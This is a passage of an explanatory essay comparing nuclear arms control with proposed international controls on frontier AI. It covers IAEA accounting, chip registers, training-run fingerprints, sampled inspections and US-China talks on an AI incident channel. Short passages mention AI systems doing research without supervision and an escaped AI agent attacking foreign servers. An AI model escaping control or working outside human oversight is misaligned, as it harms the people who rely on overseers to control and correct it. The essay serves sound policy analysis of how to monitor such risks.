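Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The great powers would keep their vetoes. Under the American plan, the Soviets had to admit inspectors and give up control of their uranium while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not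 work without Soviet consent.

Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) blame the failure of the Baruch Plan on growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, concern about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. She also reviews Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Fairer terms might have failed too, because Stalin was already building a bomb as fast as he could.

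Boudreaux and colleagues warn that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. China has reason to suspect such a motive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes a May 2026 statement in which Anthropic urged American policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". If the United States proposed a freeze after taking that advice, Beijing could easily see it as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to preserve an American lead.

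Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) want to revive the 1946 idea of international control for dangerous new technologies. If an international body ran all the largest AI data centres, any unlicensed one would be a violation in itself, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what its chips were doing. But the planners of 1946 also counted on having time to react, because they expected a country that seized the nuclear plants on its territory to need a year or more to make enough bombs to matter in a war. If a country seized a data centre with a finished model inside, it could start using the model that day.

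### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments then settled for weaker controls. The IAEA began with only limited rights to inspect, and one of its main tasks was to promote civil nuclear power. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the countries that renounced the bomb accepted inspection of all their nuclear material in return for civil technology and the promise of disarmament talks. The treaty recognised only five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967, and any member can leave with three months' notice.

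According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty, which didn't require either superpower to give up any warheads, became possible only once the two were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from other countries. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep it from West Germany.

IAEA inspectors work rather like a bank's auditors. The operator of a plant reports how much nuclear material it started the period with, how much arrived and how much left. The inspectors then measure what remains and calculate the "material unaccounted for":

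(opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300, ships 290 and ends with 507, 3 kilograms are missing. Theft is possible, but measurement errors and residue in the pipes are more common explanations. Inspectors also use cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits, and they swab surfaces for particles that could reveal secret enrichment.

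If a large reprocessing plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its annual figure could be off by 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for a weapon. Nuclear inspection has therefore never met the standard of perfect accounting that critics sometimes demand of an AI treaty.

Inspectors have had more trouble with material and plants that a government doesn't declare. Iraq ran part of its secret enrichment programme at a site where inspectors were checking declared material and finding nothing wrong. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that lets inspectors ask for access to undeclared places, but countries can refuse to sign it.

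In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were four then, and there are nine now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq, Libya and Syria broke the rules as members but never got a bomb, and Iran hid nuclear work for years. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991.

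The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and they have kept that commitment less well than the other members have kept theirs. Ferguson puts the world's stock at about 12,300 warheads, far below its Cold War peak but rising again as China builds more.

Kennedy's figure makes the treaty look slightly more effective than it was. He was worried about countries that could build a bomb, but many of them never seriously wanted one. South Korea and Taiwan did start programmes, and American pressure did more to stop them than inspectors did.

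### What the record depended on

Nuclear control depended partly on the scarcity of fissile material. Advanced chips are also scarce enough to limit who can train a frontier model, but once someone has copied a model's weights, an inspector can't account for the copies.

Agreement among governments about the danger also helped nuclear control. After Hiroshima, nobody disputed that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. American and Chinese leaders have begun to use similar language about AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Xi Jinping called for the two countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump said superintelligence "may be too super". But he has also called the technology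 "almost completely good". Two leaders can agree that humans should stay in control and still disagree about whether the next model is too dangerous to train.

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted few countries to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China share only some of that interest in limiting who has advanced AI. Both countries would suffer if criminals got a model that could shut down hospitals or help design a pathogen. But Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, and the White House's framework for AI legislation, issued in March 2026, describes "global AI dominance" as national strategy. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

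Countries such as West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend them. Governments want AI for their economies as well as their armies, so a comparable promise would have to include reliable access to good models. The export ban of June 2026 showed allies that they could lose that access overnight. O'Keefe's (2024) "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, would have member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold key inputs from countries that stayed out. This is close to the bargain in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and would attract the same complaint, that a group of advanced countries decides what everyone else may have.

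### How inspectors could check an AI agreement

If two countries banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP unless both approved, inspectors would start by counting chips. Few factories make the best chips, so manufacturers could register each one, and buyers would have to report every transfer. Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its response to a signal from a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that responds within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Nvidia has developed optional software that works on this principle.

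Small gaps in the register would matter. If a country had five million H100 chips and inspectors lost track of 1 per cent, whoever had the missing 50,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 78 days, at the efficiency assumed earlier. But those chips would draw more than 60 megawatts, not counting cooling, which would give intelligence agencies another way to find them.

Inspectors would then have to learn what the registered chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the weights it is training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, including data, code and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would pick a few short stretches of the record, repeat the calculation on a trusted computer, and check that the results match the fingerprints.

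Inspectors don't need to visit every chip. If 1 per cent of registered chips took part in a forbidden run, a random sample of *n* chips has about a 0.99^*n* chance of missing all of them. With 300 chips that chance is about 5 per cent, even if the country owns millions. But the calculation assumes that the fingerprints are genuine, and inspectors can't sample chips that were never registered.

Auditors inside companies can catch activity that chip records don't show, such as engineers letting AI systems do research without supervision. They can read internal messages, compare spending with declared projects and interview staff. A large secret project needs many people to stay quiet, so legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers could help as much as any monitoring device.

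Mauricio Baker argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that governments could reduce the difficulty of verifying AI treaties to a level they have already managed with nuclear weapons. His conclusion covers AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips and depends on two preparations. Engineers must develop affordable ways to check hardware without exposing the owner's secrets, and governments must set up a partial inspection system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly if political will emerges later.

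Nuclear history supports the case for starting early with an incomplete system. In 1963 American and Soviet negotiators couldn't agree on how many inspections a year a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. They banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests. Their first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites for verification, and the Soviets didn't let American inspectors into missile bases until a 1987 treaty. An AI treaty could likewise begin with the largest data centres, which satellites can find, and cover smaller ones later.

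However, those inspections came 24 years after the test ban, and there may be less time with AI. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a dangerous run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, published in 2025, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen of those chips would take more than six years to complete a run of that size, so the monitoring threshold leaves a wide margin. But it would also bring university laboratories and small companies under international inspection, a much bigger job than Baker had in mind. A rule about training also wouldn't cover models that already exist.

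Inspecting AI, like inspecting nuclear weapons, can expose secrets. An inspector who can verify a training run might also learn enough to copy the model, just as an inspector who examines a warhead might learn its design. The inspected country could build the inspection devices itself to prevent this, but then its rival would have to trust them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six layers of checking. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and the other three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If each layer independently caught half of all violations, the six together would miss only one in 64. Real layers would do worse, because a government that controls the building, the technicians and the police could defeat several at once. The researchers also acknowledge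 that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it, so the first preparation Baker had proposed two years earlier was still largely undone.

Anthropic has agreed to admit outside evaluators, whose work could show whether human inspectors learn anything that a company would prefer to hide.

### Four proposals

The IAEA is a better precedent for Altman's proposed AI agency than critics of the proposal often acknowledge, because it also started weak and gained most of its powers later. But it mainly checks countries without nuclear weapons. It has never limited the American or Soviet arsenal, and when it finds a violation, it can only report it to the Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers have vetoes. An AI agency would mainly need to inspect the United States and China, and both could veto any punishment. A closer precedent for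 those two countries is the treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles and checked each other directly.

Ferguson wants arms control of that kind soon. He compares 2026 to the years of the American nuclear monopoly. He thinks China, which is behind in AI and exposed to American hacking, might act before its position worsens. It might, he suggests, claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and so gain control over the island's chip factories. He proposes that the United States and China use their joint lead to stop models as capable as Claude Mythos from spreading. He also wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

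Ferguson acknowledges that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, but he argues that China has a reason to negotiate now because it is weaker and vulnerable. The Soviet Union was also weaker and vulnerable in 1946, and it chose to build a bomb. China might be more willing if the deal limited American models first, but Washington would then give up part of its lead before it had any proof of Chinese restraint. Ferguson's account of what Xi may be planning is conjecture. His fear of a crisis over Taiwan is a good reason to talk, but he gives little evidence that one is close.

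Timing is a bigger problem for Ferguson's plan to stop the spread of these models. He cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate, so a treaty on Mythos would probably come after others had matched it. The two powers would therefore have to write rules for models that nobody has built yet.

An audited slowdown, such as the one Amodei proposes, would start with companies and add governments later. This follows Baker's advice to build an inspection system before there is political support for it. Some of the promises are easy to audit. If a company says it will wait 60 days before using a new model for research, auditors should be able to check its computer logs to see whether it did. But auditors chosen by Americans won't reassure the Chinese government. For China to join, each country would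 have to let the other's inspectors in or accept records that neither could forge.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should not make stopping the spread of AI abilities their main effort. Any such attempt "would face constant erosion", they write, because the main techniques are well known and rivals catch up within months. To keep a ban working, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could undo these restrictions and leave a society that had relied on them unprepared.

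Kapoor and Narayanan would spend the money on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders have used them to make software safer. The two want AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They don't reject every control. Testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading widely.

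They are probably right about hacking, where the delays are short and repairs are possible, but resilience offers much less protection against a pathogen that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine. They are less convincing on nuclear history. They write that nobody had to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, but exporting countries formed a suppliers' group after India's 1974 test, and the IAEA widened its inspections after it discovered Iraq's hidden nuclear program. Governments repaired those controls when they eroded, though they had far more time between repairs than an AI regime would get.

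The two admit that governments have so far done little to improve resilience, which needs money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies. If that doesn't change, the months of delay from a control will be wasted. Governments could use the delay better by deciding beforehand which systems to repair and who will pay.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun talks on AI safety, but so far neither has accepted inspections. Biden's officials met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start a new round of talks, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. On 24 September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first session under Trump had recently taken place.

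At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about AI's risks and benefits, and a separate channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents. The next exchange was due by November. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share.

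Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised that the two sides would advance the dialogue at Trump's next meeting with Xi. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate working session.

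In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved.

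That last promise is the most specific, but it doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new promise. An outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered a decision or simply approved what a computer recommended. Both governments have a selfish reason to keep the promise, since neither wants its own machines to start a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns that commanders may still come to rely on computer recommendations under the pressure of war.

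The incident channel has better nuclear precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests a similar trigger for AI, such as an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, so that it could notify the other. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

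The Chernobyl accident of 1986 shows why the threshold should be in writing. Swedish monitors detected the radiation before the Soviet government admitted the accident, and within months countries had agreed on a convention requiring early warning of such accidents. An escaped AI agent emits no radiation for neighbouring countries to detect. They may see only an attack from a foreign server and have to guess whether another government ordered it.

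Chris McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Through older military channels, officers held talks in Washington in early November on crisis communication and in Shanghai two weeks later on dangerous encounters at sea, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year within days of that report.
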